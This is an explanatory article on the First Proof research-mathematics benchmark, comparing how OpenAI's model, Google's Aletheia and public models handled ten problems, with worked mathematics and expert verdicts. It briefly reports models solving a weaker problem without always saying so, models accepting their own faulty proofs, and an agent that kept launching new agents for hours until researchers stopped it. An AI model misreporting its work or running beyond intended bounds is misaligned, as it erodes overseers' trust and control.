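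By the usual standards of mathematics, extending a known theorem with a known method can be original work. Blumberg, Hill and Lawson include their proof for problem 5 in a research paper, although they acknowledge at every stage that it follows Hill and Yarnall closely. It would be unfair to call the same argument derivative when a model writes it. First Proof's criterion also did not require new methods.

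Originality matters more when one uses a solved problem to predict what a model can do next. Kolda thinks AI systems can probably solve a problem when a solution is accessible to them, even if it uses different terminology or they must piece it together from several sources. She expects their chances to depend on how common the general approach is in the literature. If she is right, success on problems 5, 9 and 10 is good evidence that a model will be useful on the many research questions that resemble published ones, but much weaker evidence about questions nobody knows how to approach.

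The three problems left different amounts of work to the solver. For problem 10, the efficient multiplication method was already published, and the solver had to see that it applied and combine it with a preconditioner. Problem 5 required finding the correct general statement, after which the older proof needed only modest changes. Problem 9 left the most room for new work. The 2024 paper points to the equations, but other solvers have found at least two proofs of the converse that differ from Kileel's. If OpenAI's model found its own proof of the converse, that would be the most original part of these three attempts.

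Turning off web search would not settle where a model's ideas came from. The best public-model answer to problem 9 came from a prompt that told the model not to search, but the model could still have learned the 2024 theorem in training. Specialists in each field could learn more, without access to the model, by checking OpenAI's published proofs against these sources for shared notation, the same order of steps and unexplained choices that make sense only in the earlier paper.

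Kolda plans to use parts of the AI answer in her own work on the problem, and hopes "to do a better job at attribution of the ideas".

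## Why did the attempt at problem 2 fail?

OpenAI has not said which step of its attempt at problem 2 is wrong or who found the mistake, and no other public account of either has surfaced. The error is probably in the hardest part of the problem, which is showing that a certain integral is not zero. ChatGPT's answer failed there because of a claim that a function is zero in places where it cannot be, and OpenAI's attempt relies on the same kind of function. Paul Nelson, who set the problem, and Google's Aletheia each found a correct proof.

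### One function for every representation

A representation of a group assigns each element a linear transformation of a vector space, so that multiplying elements corresponds to doing the transformations one after another. Nelson's problem concerns two groups of invertible matrices, GL(n) and GL(n+1), with entries from a number system such as the 3-adic numbers. A 3-adic integer is like a whole number whose base-3 digits may continue forever to the left. Two 3-adic integers are close together if their difference is divisible by a high power of 3. Allowing division by 3 gives the rest of the 3-adic numbers.

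For the representations in this problem, the vectors can be functions on the group, called Whittaker functions. The problem starts with a representation Π of the larger group and asks whether Π always contains a function W that works for every representation π of the smaller group. "Works" means that π contains some function V for which the integral

∫ W(diag(g, 1) u) V(g) |det g|^(s − 1/2) dg

is finite and nonzero for every complex number s. Here g ranges over GL(n), except that matrices differing only by an upper-triangular factor with ones on its diagonal count once. The matrix diag(g, 1) is g with an extra 1 in a new bottom-right corner, and u is the identity matrix with one extra entry, Q, just above that corner. Q depends on the conductor of π, a power of 3 that measures how much fine detail π has. If the conductor is 9, for example, one can take Q = 1/9.

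The problem can be seen as a game in which the solver picks W, an opponent picks π, the solver responds with V, and the opponent picks s. If the opponent had to pick π first, the solver would win easily. The solver could take any V that equals 1 at the identity matrix, then choose a W that vanishes except very close to the identity, where V and everything else in the integral are constant. The integral would then be that of a nonzero constant over a small region, so it would not be zero.

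In the real game this fails, because however narrow W is, some π varies on a finer scale. When n = 1, g is a nonzero 3-adic number and π is a character, a function χ with χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b). For 3-adic integers g not divisible by 3, χ(g) depends only on the remainder when g is divided by some power of 3, and the smallest such power is the conductor of χ. Suppose W(g) is 1 when g leaves remainder 1 on division by 81, and 0 otherwise. This W works for every character with conductor up to 81, but the integral is zero for half of the characters with conductor 243. The solver can't fix this by choosing a different V, because when n = 1 the only choices are multiples of χ.

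In some of the First Proof team's trials, public models solved a weaker problem by choosing W after π. According to Nelson's comments, which Abouzaid and colleagues published with the solutions, the models only sometimes acknowledged that the problem was weaker.

### Reducing the problem to a simpler integral

The solution is to make W broad instead of narrow. The first step is to remove u from the integral. Matrix multiplication gives diag(g, 1)u = u′ diag(g, 1), where u′ is upper triangular with ones on its diagonal. By the definition of a Whittaker function, the factor u′ on the left multiplies W by ψ(−Qgₙₙ), where gₙₙ is the bottom-right entry of g. For a 3-adic number x, ψ(x) is e^(2πi{x}), where {x} is the fractional part of x. This is a complex number of size 1, and it equals 1 if x is a 3-adic integer.

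Now let K be the group of n×n matrices whose entries are 3-adic integers and whose determinant is not divisible by 3. Choose W to equal 1 on K and to vanish everywhere else, apart from the values that the Whittaker rule forces. A known theorem guarantees that every Π contains such a function. K is compact, so the integral is finite, and every determinant in K has 3-adic size 1, so s disappears. What remains is

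∫ ψ(−Qkₙₙ) V(k) dk, with k ranging over K.

This W does not depend on π, so the order of the choices is no longer an obstacle. The solver only has to find, for each π, a V that makes the last integral nonzero. Nelson calls this "the key point". His proof and Aletheia's use this W. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro also chose a suitable W and got this far in its best answer.

### Why the integrand cannot be constant

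The smallest case shows why the last step is hard. Let n = 1, and let χ be the quadratic character with conductor 3, which equals 1 on numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3 and −1 on those that leave remainder 2. The integral is then the average of the terms χ(k)ψ(−Qk), one for each possible remainder, so it is zero exactly when their sum is zero. The correct Q is 1/3, but other values are also instructive.

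| Q | Terms | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | −1/2 − i√3/2 and 1/2 − i√3/2 | −i√3 |
| 1/9 | Six terms, in two groups of three that each cancel | 0 |

With Q = 1/3, the two terms differ. Their real parts cancel and their imaginary parts add up to −√3. The sum is nonzero only because Q matches the conductor, so a correct proof has to use that match.

Sums like this are called Gauss sums. For a character with conductor N, a power of 3 greater than 1, there are 2N/3 terms of size 1, and the sum has size √N, so it is never zero. If N is 81, the 54 terms mostly cancel and add up to a number of size 9, compared with 54 if they were all equal.

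ChatGPT nevertheless tried to choose V so that the integrand would be constant wherever it was nonzero. This approach solves the easy version of the problem, but it cannot work here because when n = 1 the solver has no real choice of V, and the integrand usually varies. Nelson presumably calls it "typically non-constant" because there are exceptions. For example, both terms are −i for the 2-adic numbers and the character with conductor 4.

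For larger n there are many possible functions V, but multiplying a matrix by a number z always multiplies the value of V by ω(z), where ω is a character called the central character of π. Since ω(z) is never zero, a V that is nonzero at a matrix k must also be nonzero at 2k, 4k and so on. At these multiples zk, the integrand is proportional to ω(z)ψ(−Qzkₙₙ), which is essentially the one-dimensional integrand. Over the 3-adic numbers, this expression cannot be constant if the conductor of ω is greater than 1, and the proof has to cover such π too.

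To find the exact error, Nelson looked for the first place where ChatGPT claimed that V vanishes on more matrices than it can, and found it in a "standard Howe-vector existence result". A Howe vector is, roughly, a Whittaker function designed to be concentrated near the identity. The condition ChatGPT stated fails for every π because it contradicts the existence of the central character.

### Aletheia's proof

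Aletheia's proof, which Feng and colleagues published in full, assumes that the integral is zero for every V in a certain family and derives a contradiction. This avoids evaluating the integral.

The family comes from a 1981 theorem of Hervé Jacquet, Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro and Joseph Shalika. Let K(N) be the group of matrices in K whose bottom row leaves remainders (0, …, 0, 1) on division by N. If π has conductor N, it contains a function V₀, the newvector, that equals 1 at the identity and does not change when its argument is multiplied on the right by a matrix in K(N). The conductor is the smallest power of 3 for which π contains a nonzero function with this invariance, so if N is greater than 1, no nonzero function in π is invariant under the larger group K(N/3).

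If N = 1, then ψ(−Qkₙₙ) and V₀ both equal 1 on K, so the integral is the volume of K. For larger N, suppose that V₀ and all its translates by matrices in K make the integral zero. The argument then has five steps.

1. Sort the matrices in K by the remainders of their bottom rows on division by N. For each possible row r, let H(r) be the integral of V₀ over the matrices with that row.
2. Translating V₀ has the effect of replacing kₙₙ with the product of the bottom row of k and a column y. By choosing the translate, one can make y any column with at least one entry not divisible by 3. The assumption therefore means that the Fourier transform of H is zero at all such y.
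3. The transform can be nonzero only at columns whose entries are all divisible by 3. Fourier inversion rebuilds H from waves with those frequencies, and such waves do not change when one adds multiples of N/3 to the entries of r. So H does not change either.
4. At the row (0, …, 0, 1), H equals the volume of K(N), because V₀ is 1 on that group. There are 3ⁿ rows that differ from this one by multiples of N/3, and adding up H over them gives 3ⁿ times the volume, a positive number.
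5. The same total is the integral of V₀ over K(N/3). But averaging V₀ over K(N/3) produces a function that multiplication by K(N/3) does not change, and the only such function in π is zero. So the total is zero, which contradicts step 4.

At least one translate of V₀ must therefore make the integral nonzero.

For n = 1 and N = 9, H(r) is a constant multiple of χ(r). Step 3 would make χ take the same value at 1, 4 and 7. Then χ(r) would depend only on r mod 3, so its conductor would be at most 3 instead of 9. The values of χ there are actually the three cube roots of 1, which add up to zero, as step 5 requires.

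The proof uses two substantial results from the literature, the theorem that supplies W and the theorem about newvectors. Feng and colleagues wanted more precise references to both but called the solution otherwise "flawless".

### Nelson's proof

Nelson specifies V and calculates the integral exactly. He obtains V from the newvector by multiplying the last column of its argument by Q. His main tool is a functional equation that Roger Godement and Jacquet proved in 1972. It converts an integral over matrices into another integral, in which a Fourier transform replaces one of the functions.

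Nelson chooses that function so that the first integral is the one in the problem, with its oscillating factor ψ. In the second integral, on the other side of the equation, the Fourier transform and an accompanying factor are constant on K(N) and vanish outside it. The newvector equals 1 throughout K(N), so the integrand is constant there, but only after the Fourier transform, and the second integral is a constant times the group's volume.

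If K has volume 1 and π is unitary (its transformations preserve lengths), the original integral has size N^(n/2) times the volume of K(N). For n = 1 and N = 3 this gives √3 × 1/2, the size of the average of the two terms in the table. For n = 2 and N = 3 it gives 3 × 1/8, or 3/8.

Aletheia's argument shows that a suitable V exists, which is all the problem asks, but does not identify V or give the value of the integral. Nelson's formula gives both. He writes that such results help number theorists turn questions about L-functions, relatives of the Riemann zeta function, into questions about how evenly certain functions spread out. Researchers had already used the n = 1 case this way. For general n, Andrew Booker, M. Krishnamurthy and Min Lee had a similar result in 2020, but it averaged over many matrices like u instead of using one.

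### What is known about OpenAI's error

When OpenAI withdrew the attempt, it partly credited the First Proof team's commentary. That commentary covers only public models, so it cannot have identified the error directly.

Nelson's comments could still have helped someone find the error, because they describe two possible mistakes: letting W depend on π, and claiming that V vanishes where it cannot. The second seems more likely to apply, since OpenAI's attempt also relies on a Howe vector, but using one isn't a mistake in itself. A specialist would have to read OpenAI's text to establish that the internal model made ChatGPT's false claim about where the function vanishes, and no such reading has surfaced.

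It is also uncertain when the discovery was made. In *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) reported potential holes on 14 February. If those holes were in this attempt, the first doubts arose within a day. Otherwise, they arose during the six days before the withdrawal.

It may also be impossible to learn how the error got into the attempt, because OpenAI did not keep clear transcript records, according to The Stack. The false step could have been in the first draft or been introduced during the back-and-forth with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT model that Nelson tested made a false claim about Howe vectors, and if the model that checked the attempt was similar, it could easily have approved such a claim.

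### How reliable is expert feedback after a week?

OpenAI's experts had a harder task than the people who corrected them, because the correctors could learn from Nelson's solution and comments which integral mattered and which shortcut could not work. Howlett reports that experts began to question several credible-looking attempts at First Proof problems almost as soon as the team released the answers.

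Google's team had similar trouble with early verdicts. Before the deadline, Feng and colleagues rated six solutions from two versions of Aletheia as correct. They later withdrew one rating, for a solution to problem 8 that all three experts had accepted after "quick appraisals". On closer examination, one expert found it "sketchy in some important places". OpenAI also withdrew one of six ratings. These numbers are too small to establish an error rate.

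Early rejections were even less reliable. Feng and colleagues initially rated three solutions incorrect or probably incorrect, but two turned out to be correct. One was a long proof for problem 7 that arrived late and that few people on the team could judge. The other was a solution to problem 10 that they had marked wrong because of a miscommunication with an expert. OpenAI's experts may have made similar mistakes, but these would not appear in the company's announcements, which list no rejected attempts except the one at problem 2.

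An expert with little time can still catch errors by first testing a proof on the smallest case. ChatGPT's strategy for problem 2 fails for n = 1 and conductor 3, where the integral reduces to two unequal terms. If OpenAI's attempt used the same strategy, its experts could have rejected it after a few minutes of calculation.

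## What became of problems 1, 3, 7 and 8?

OpenAI's attempts at these four problems are unresolved, because nobody is known to have published a judgement on them. Its answers to problems 1 and 8 agree with the published ones, but its answer to problem 7 contradicts the published one. On problem 3, the model disputed the question and did not construct what the problem asks for.

| Problem | Published answer | Answer in OpenAI's attempt |
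| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No, the shifted and unshifted measures are mutually singular | The same |
| 3 | Yes, with an explicit random process | The question is not well posed; no process given |
| 7 | No | Yes, with a claimed example |
| 8 | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI is not known to have reported the result of its review. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, June 2026) uses 21 First Proof proofs with clear expert verdicts to test an automated checker. They include OpenAI's attempts at problems 2, 4 and 6, but not those at 1, 3, 7 and 8. The attempts at problems 5, 9 and 10 are also missing, so omission is not a sign of rejection.

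Most of the recorded errors on these problems come from the First Proof team's tests of public models, which solved none of the four.

### Problem 1: shifting a random field

The random fields in Martin Hairer's problem are defined on a three-dimensional box whose opposite faces are joined. The simplest is the free field, which can be built from infinitely many independent random numbers drawn from bell curves, one for each wave that fits in the box. The Φ⁴₃ measure, where the 3 is the dimension, changes the probabilities by penalising the fourth power of the field Φ. These fields are so rough that they have averages over regions but no values at points. Even Φ² is defined only after subtracting an infinite constant.

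A shift adds the same smooth function ψ to every field. Hairer asked whether the same events have probability zero before and after the shift. They do for a single bell-curve number, because adding 0.1 makes some outcomes likelier but none impossible. But adding 0.1 to every number in an infinite sequence of independent standard bell-curve numbers changes the long-run average from 0 to 0.1, so the event that the average is 0 has probability 1 before the shift and 0 after it. Two distributions that an event separates in this way are called mutually singular. If the k-th number is shifted by only 1/k, the shifts shrink fast enough that the two distributions are not mutually singular.

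A smooth shift of the free field also preserves which events have probability zero. In two dimensions, the Φ⁴ measure has the same events of probability zero as the free field, so this holds for it too. In three dimensions, the two measures are mutually singular. This was implicit in James Glimm's work in 1968, and *The Φ⁴₃ measure via Girsanov's theorem* (Barashkov and Gubinelli, 2020) gives a self-contained proof. The public model that equated the two measures therefore started from a false premise.

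Every nonzero smooth shift of the Φ⁴₃ measure produces a measure that is mutually singular with the original. Showing that the premise is false does not prove this, because the measure could still tolerate smooth shifts for some other reason. Hairer explains that three is exactly the borderline dimension for this property.

A tempting argument reaches this answer quickly. Formally, the Φ⁴₃ measure gives each field the weight exp(−E), where E is the integral of

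½|∇Φ|² + ¼Φ⁴ − ½CΦ², with C = 3c₁ − 9c₂.

Both constants are infinite. The free field's average of Φ² is c₁, while c₂ grows only logarithmically as one includes finer detail. Comparing a field's weight before and after the shift produces several terms, including

½ψ²(3Φ² − C) = (3/2)ψ²(Φ² − c₁) + (9/2)c₂ψ².

Subtracting c₁ keeps Φ² from diverging, but nothing cancels c₂. The ratio of the weights therefore seems to diverge, which suggests that the measures are mutually singular.

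Hairer and his co-author Jacopo Peroni, whose proof Abouzaid and colleagues published, point out two gaps in this argument. The ratio also contains the term ψ(Φ³ − CΦ), and subtracting CΦ from Φ³ does not produce a well-defined random field. Its correlation between two points would grow like one over the cube of their distance as the points approach each other, which is too fast to integrate in three dimensions.

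The other gap is that diverging weights do not prove that the measures change in the limit. For example, suppose each point x in the interval from 0 to 1 has weight exp(−n cos(nx)), rescaled so that the total probability is 1. As n grows, the exponent's oscillations become larger and faster, but the probability of any fixed subinterval tends to its length.

Hairer and Peroni use no weights. They blur the field by keeping only waves up to frequency N, compute Φ³ − 3c₁Φ + 9c₂Φ with the constants for that N, and integrate the result against ψ. Then they divide by (log N)^γ, where γ is between ½ and 1. Before the division, the random part is typically at most about √(log N) in size, while the shift adds a term that grows at least as fast as log N.

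Suppose γ = ¾, ignoring constant factors. When log N is 10,000, the random part is about 100 and the shift adds 10,000. Dividing both by (log N)^γ, which is 1,000, gives 0.1 and 10. When log N is 100 million, the divisor is 1 million and the results are 0.01 and 100. As N grows, the test tends to zero for unshifted fields and diverges for shifted ones, so the event "the test tends to zero" separates the two measures.

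OpenAI's model used essentially the same test in *First Proof?*. It blurred the field at distances of exp(−eⁿ), whose logarithm has size eⁿ, and suggested the same power, ¾. It also explicitly avoided the first gap by not assuming that the cube has a limit. The attempt still depends on the proposition that the model assembled from estimates in the literature. In that proposition, the model subtracts the logarithmic term that Hairer and Peroni add, but it leaves the sign of the term's constant open, so the difference may be only a matter of convention. If the sign is wrong, the test also diverges for unshifted fields and can't distinguish them from shifted ones, although changing a minus to a plus would fix it.

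### How much of problem 1 was already public?

The sketch on Hairer's homepage revealed both the answer and the outline of a proof. Abouzaid and colleagues rejected GPT-5.2 Pro's use of it because mathematicians do not accept a result based only on a rough sketch in an unpublished note.

The published literature also contained much of the method. In *Singularity of Solutions to Singular SPDEs* (2024), Hairer, Kusuoka and Nagoji showed that the Φ⁴₃ measure and the free field are mutually singular. Hairer and Peroni write that their proof relies strongly on ideas from that paper, and two of their technical lemmas are very similar to lemmas in it. A solver who found the paper would still have had to adapt the method to detect a shift.

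OpenAI's attempt cites neither the sketch nor the 2024 paper among its eight references. It closely matches Hairer and Peroni's test, but the model could have got the idea from either source or from its own work. Even if specialists accept the attempt, it will therefore be weak evidence of originality.

### Problem 3: a random process with given long-run probabilities

A Markov chain is a random process that jumps between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities for being in each state that stays the same after every jump. For the chains here, it gives the long-run share of time spent in each state. In Lauren Williams's problem, the states are the orderings of a list of distinct labels, and the target stationary distribution comes from interpolation ASEP polynomials.

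A chain is easy to construct if one may use the target probabilities. Suppose there are two states, A with weight 1 and B with weight 3, so the chain should spend a quarter of its time in A. The Metropolis–Hastings method proposes a jump to the other state at every step. It always accepts a jump from A to B, because B has the larger weight, and accepts a jump from B to A with probability 1/3, the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger.

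In the stationary distribution, the probability of being in A and jumping to B is ¼ × 1 = ¼. The probability of being in B and jumping to A is ¾ × ⅓ = ¼. The two flows cancel, so the probabilities stay at ¼ and ¾. The same method works for any weights, so we learn nothing about these particular polynomials from it.

The best answers from public models used this recipe anyway. Some replaced the polynomials with an equivalent formula, but the recipe was still just as trivial. Others instead dealt with a question about ordinary ASEP and Macdonald polynomials that Williams and two co-authors had already answered.

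Williams and Houcine Ben Dali found a chain in which particles move around a ring and push one another out of place. The chain depends on a number t and on one number xᵢ for each position. The smallest case has two positions, one holding a particle labelled 2 and the other vacant. If t = ½, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, the target weight is 1 when the particle is at position 1 and 3 when it is at position 2, as in the example above.

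At each step of their chain, a bell rings at one of the two positions, each with probability ½ for these numbers. If the bell rings at position 1, the particle ends up at position 2. If it rings at position 2, the particle moves to position 1 if it isn't already there. The vacancy then pushes it back to position 2 with probability ½. The particle therefore ends the step at position 1 with probability ½ × ½ = ¼ and at position 2 with probability ¾, as required.

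Both probabilities of ½ come from simple fractions in t, x₁ and x₂, so running the chain doesn't require knowing the target weights. This matters much more in larger cases, such as ten positions, where there are 3,628,800 orderings and the same kinds of local move produce the right long-run probability for each one.

OpenAI's model did not construct a chain, on the grounds that the problem does not specify the values of t and the xᵢ, and that for some values the targets are not probabilities. Its example also has two positions, with weights x₁ − 1/t and x₂ − 1, each divided by their sum. With t = 2, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10, the supposed probabilities are −1/17 and 18/17.

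The calculation is right, and the problem statement omits the range. But the model's formula gives ¼ and ¾ for the values in the earlier example. Ben Dali and Williams supply the range in one line of their solution, taking t between 0 and 1 and every xᵢ greater than 1/tⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of positions. The model suggested that a suitable range would make the problem meaningful, but it did not choose one and continue. There appears to be no published judgement of this attempt, but a referee would have no Markov chain to check and could credit it only with noticing the missing range.

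### Problem 7: symmetries of order 2

A closed manifold is a space of finite extent without a boundary, such as a circle or the surface of a ball. Unwrapping it completely gives its universal cover, which for a circle is a line. The fundamental group consists of the moves of the universal cover that send each point to one that wraps onto the same place in the manifold. For the circle, these are the translations of the line by whole turns. Except for the move that does nothing, every move in a fundamental group shifts every point.

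Shmuel Weinberger asked about spaces whose fundamental group is a uniform lattice, a discrete group of symmetries with a compact quotient. If the universal cover of such a space has the rational homology of a point, can the group contain an element of order 2, a symmetry that undoes itself when repeated? If the universal cover could be shrunk to a point, the answer would be no, because a classical theorem would force every symmetry of order 2 to have a fixed point. Rational homology misses some kinds of structure, so the theorem does not apply under Weinberger's weaker condition.

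The published answer is still no. Feng and colleagues note that Weinberger's book described the question as open before Cappell, Weinberger and Yan solved it.

A simple count seems to prove this answer. The Euler characteristic of a space is an alternating sum of the sizes of its homology groups, and for a point it is 1. A move of order 2 with no fixed points pairs up the points of the universal cover. Identifying the two points in each pair should halve the Euler characteristic, but it cannot be ½.

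Halving the Euler characteristic is valid for spaces built from finitely many pieces, but the universal cover here needs infinitely many. On the infinite-dimensional sphere, for example, exchanging every point with its opposite leaves no point fixed, but the sphere and its quotient both have the rational homology of a point, so both have Euler characteristic 1. Weinberger gave a three-dimensional example, so halving can also fail in finite dimensions. One of Aletheia's two attempts made this mistake, and experts accepted the other.

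Public models also relied on a false lemma about the Lefschetz number, which measures how a map acts on homology. On a compact space, a map with a nonzero Lefschetz number must have a fixed point. Weinberger refuted the models' version for non-compact spaces with a translation of the line, which has no fixed point but has Lefschetz number −1 in the sense the models used.

Other arguments used Poincaré duality, a symmetry that pairs a closed manifold's low-dimensional homology with its high-dimensional homology. Jim Fowler had already constructed spaces that satisfy rational Poincaré duality, look rationally like finite complexes, and have lattices with elements of finite order as their fundamental groups. An argument that used only duality and finiteness would rule out these spaces too, so a correct proof has to use some other property of manifolds.

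OpenAI's attempt starts by building a similar space. Its model took a closed hyperbolic manifold N of odd dimension n, at least 5, whose fundamental group is a lattice in SO⁺(n, 1). The group Spin(n, 1) covers SO⁺(n, 1) twice, so each element of the lattice lifts to two elements. The lifts form a larger lattice, which contains an element z of order 2 that commutes with every other element. The model then described a finite complex X whose fundamental group is this larger lattice, whose universal cover has the rational homology of a point, and which satisfies rational Poincaré duality. It chose an odd dimension because the obstruction to making X finite is a multiple of the Euler characteristic of N, which is zero in odd dimensions.

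The remaining step is to turn X into a manifold by surgery, a method of cutting and replacing pieces. Surgery works only if an algebraic obstruction vanishes, and the published theorem makes this step suspect. The algebra splits into a part where z acts as 1 and a part where it acts as −1. X contributes nothing to the second part, so the model concluded that the obstruction there is zero. But surgery compares X with an actual manifold mapped to it, and that manifold can contribute to the second part. The model did not explain why this contribution would vanish. No specialist is known to have confirmed that this is the error.

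The two answers could both be right only if they concerned different questions. Sun found one ambiguity in the problem, which does not say whether the semisimple group is linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices. Experts in this area assume that it is. This ambiguity does not reconcile the answers, because Spin(n, 1) is also linear.

### Problem 8: smoothing a surface with corners

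Mohammed Abouzaid's problem is set in a four-dimensional space whose coordinates are two positions, q₁ and q₂, and two momenta, p₁ and p₂. A surface in this space is Lagrangian if, for every small patch of it, the signed areas of the patch's projections onto the (q₁, p₁) and (q₂, p₂) planes add up to zero.

One example starts with a square in each of these planes and combines every point on the outline of the first with every point on the outline of the second. The resulting surface has 16 flat faces and 16 corners, with four faces meeting at each corner. It is Lagrangian because the shadows of each face are line segments or points, which have no area.

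One can smooth this surface by rounding the corners of both squares. The smoothing must also be a Hamiltonian isotopy, the kind of motion that the equations of mechanics generate. In this example, each rounded square must therefore always enclose the same area as the original, so a curve that cuts off part of a corner must bulge out elsewhere.

Linear algebra shows that every genuine corner with four faces becomes a corner of this example after a suitable change of coordinates, so the same rounding works near any single corner. Both of the best public-model answers include this part, with essentially the same argument as Abouzaid's solution.

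The hard part is joining the corners along the edges. Each corner has its own coordinates, so the same displacement across an edge may have length 1 in the coordinates at one end and length 2 in those at the other. If so, the rounded profile has to stretch gradually along the edge, but stretching alone makes the surface stop being Lagrangian.

Public models failed at this stage. One assumed that neighbourhoods of the edges and corners could be disjoint. The other smoothed the corners first, which changed the surface near the edges, so its method for the edges no longer applied. Repairing these answers would require calculations that become extremely burdensome in more general settings. Abouzaid therefore designed his proof to avoid most of these calculations and to extend easily to other spaces and higher dimensions.

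OpenAI's model made neither of the recorded errors and attempted the calculations directly. It let the neighbourhoods of edges and corners overlap, and set out to show that the two roundings agree on the overlap. To handle the changing scale, it stretched the profile gradually and moved the surface slightly in the edge's momentum direction. It chose the size of this movement to cancel the area created by the stretching, and a short calculation confirms the cancellation.

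The attempt nevertheless leaves open whether the edge and corner pieces match. Its rounding curve treats one face along an edge as the position side and the other as the momentum side, and the coordinates at each corner determine which is which. It includes no argument that a face on the position side at one end of an edge is also on the position side at the other end. If the roles are reversed, the edge piece and the corner piece do not coincide as written.

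A rounding curve that treats both sides alike would probably fix this. Reviewers could still disagree about whether that is a minor revision. They disagreed about this for Aletheia's proof, where the doubters wanted more detail on extending the smoothing from the corners along the edges.

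## How did other AI systems do on the same problems?

The best public models solved two of the ten problems from a single prompt, and outside teams working with public models added one more to that total. Google's Aletheia solved six, by the majority verdict of the experts its team consulted. Together, OpenAI and Google solved eight problems, all except 1 and 3.

### The First Proof team's tests

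Abouzaid and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on 4 and 5 February, using two prompts. In both, they told the model that the question has an answer and asked for a complete, rigorous proof that met the standards of the mathematical literature. In one they also warned that the answer might not be on the internet, and in the other they told the model to reason its way to the answer without searching the web. They sent no follow-up messages and did not repeat any query.

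The models solved only problems 9 and 10. Their next-best attempt was on problem 5, with the right theorem but a flawed proof. Daniel Litt told Scientific American in February that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models, so the result was at the low end of his forecast.

Web search gave no obvious advantage. The best answer to problem 9 and the only attempt at the general case of problem 4 both came from the prompt that forbade searching.

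### How Aletheia worked

Aletheia is a harness built on Google's Gemini models. Feng and colleagues pasted in the text of each problem unchanged and ran two versions of the harness. Aletheia A used the same base model as Gemini 3 Deep Think, and Aletheia B used a Gemini base model from January 2026.

Each resulting proof then went through one more automatic check by Gemini 3 Deep Think, using a prompt the team had written in advance. The prompt instructed the model to act as a referee for a leading journal, analyse the problem independently, go through the proof line by line and judge it "correct", "fixable" or "wrong". The team kept correct proofs unchanged. The model wrote a complete corrected version of each fixable proof and explained the errors in each wrong one, which the team then left out. As a result, the team left out Aletheia B's proof for problem 3, and the model rewrote Aletheia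 A's proofs for problems 5 and 7.

Neither version ended up with an answer to problems 1, 3, 4 or 6. Both answered the other six, and the team chose a preferred answer to each. Between two and four experts assessed the preferred answers to problems 2, 5, 7, 9 and 10, and all of them accepted those answers. The experts disagreed about whether to accept the preferred answer to problem 8.

Of the two versions' twelve answers, nine were correct, counting the disputed proof for problem 8. Aletheia B used an outdated definition in problem 5, and Aletheia A's proof for problem 8 had gaps. Aletheia A's proof for problem 7 contained a fatal error that remained even after the final check rewrote the proof. Sun later used both versions' proofs for problem 7 to test an automated checker, and also treated A's as invalid and B's as valid.

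The team briefly ran a third version, which it forced to use more computation on drafting. That version solved problems 2 and 9 before the team stopped it to save computation. Aletheia A also solved both problems, so the third version did not raise the score.

### Why did the experts disagree about problem 8?

Four specialists in symplectic geometry and three mathematicians from neighbouring fields assessed the preferred proof for problem 8. One person in each group rejected it.

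The dispute was about Feng and colleagues' standard, "publishable after minor revisions". A referee who recommends minor revisions thinks that the argument works and that the author can supply what is missing without new ideas, for example by adding a precise citation or a routine calculation. A step that the author has only sketched is harder to classify, because a referee who immediately sees how to complete it will call the repair minor, while one who would have to work it out may not.

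Aletheia sketched two such steps in its proof: extending the smoothing along the edges, which troubled the sceptics most, and showing that the whole motion is Hamiltonian, as the problem requires. One supporter admitted that the solution was not perfect but thought it "reasonable to count it as a correct proof".

If a proof had to satisfy every expert, Aletheia would have five problems, the same number as OpenAI. First Proof also asks in its FAQ for exact statement numbers in citations, and Feng and colleagues concede that many of their solutions lack them, so a strict reading would lower the score further. Judging was also difficult in the second batch, where Scientific American described "accept with minor revisions" as a "somewhat murky threshold" that left some scores slightly uncertain. Since OpenAI published no expert counts, Aletheia's six against OpenAI's five is weak evidence that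 Aletheia was the better system.

### Outside teams

Amateurs and professional mathematicians also spent the week building harnesses in which several models checked one another's work. Scientific American reported in March that all these efforts solved only one problem beyond the two solved in the First Proof team's tests. The article does not identify that problem.

Armstrong and colleagues believed they had AI solutions to problems 3 and 10, and they describe their method. When a model got stuck, they asked it to plan several approaches for separate agents to explore. When it produced a purported proof, they told it to look for errors. They also had one model take the proof apart and rewrite each statement, and a second model audit the rewritten version. Models often accepted their own faulty proofs, but when told to be ruthless they could find errors even in proofs for problems they could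 not solve.

When the researchers let a model use unlimited agents, it kept launching new ones for hours until they shut it down. In another run, a model found a very recent write-up that claimed almost exactly the theorem it needed. The researchers suspected that a competing team had written it, and they banned references from 2026 from then on. First Proof had kept its own solutions off the internet, but within the week other people's unchecked attempts could already contaminate a search.

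*A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes how one person spent about 48 hours passing work between two copies of Anthropic's Claude, which wrote proofs, and OpenAI's Codex, which checked them. It reports a solution to problem 10 within half an hour. In *Diary on the "First Proof" Competition* (2026), Althöfer and Wolz describe sending answers back and forth among several AI systems. They found most of the results "not fully satisfying".

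According to gu-log's *A Coding AI Just Solved a University Math Problem* (2026), Michael Truell, the founder of the coding company Cursor, announced that its system had solved problem 6 after running on its own for four days. The article dates from 5 March, when Spielman's proof and OpenAI's had both been public for weeks, so the claim is not comparable with the February results.

### Eight problems in all

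| Problem | Public models, single prompt | Aletheia (experts who accepted it) | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Not solved | No answer | No known verdict |
| 2 | Not solved | Correct (4 of 4) | Incorrect |
| 3 | Not solved | No answer | No known verdict |
| 4 | Not solved | No answer | Judged correct |
| 5 | Right theorem, flawed proof | Correct (4 of 4) | Judged correct |
| 6 | Not solved | No answer | Judged correct |
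| 7 | Not solved | Correct (3 of 3) | No known verdict |
| 8 | Not solved | Disputed (5 of 7) | No known verdict |
| 9 | Essentially correct | Correct (4 of 4) | Judged correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct (2 of 2) | Judged correct |

Both companies solved problems 5, 9 and 10. Only OpenAI solved 4 and 6, and only Aletheia is known to have solved 2, 7 and 8, which makes eight in all. The total falls to seven if the two sceptics are right about problem 8 and OpenAI's attempt at it also fails. It could rise only if a solution to problem 1 or 3 is confirmed. OpenAI's attempt at problem 1 has no verdict, and Armstrong and colleagues were still auditing their solution to problem 3 when they wrote their account.

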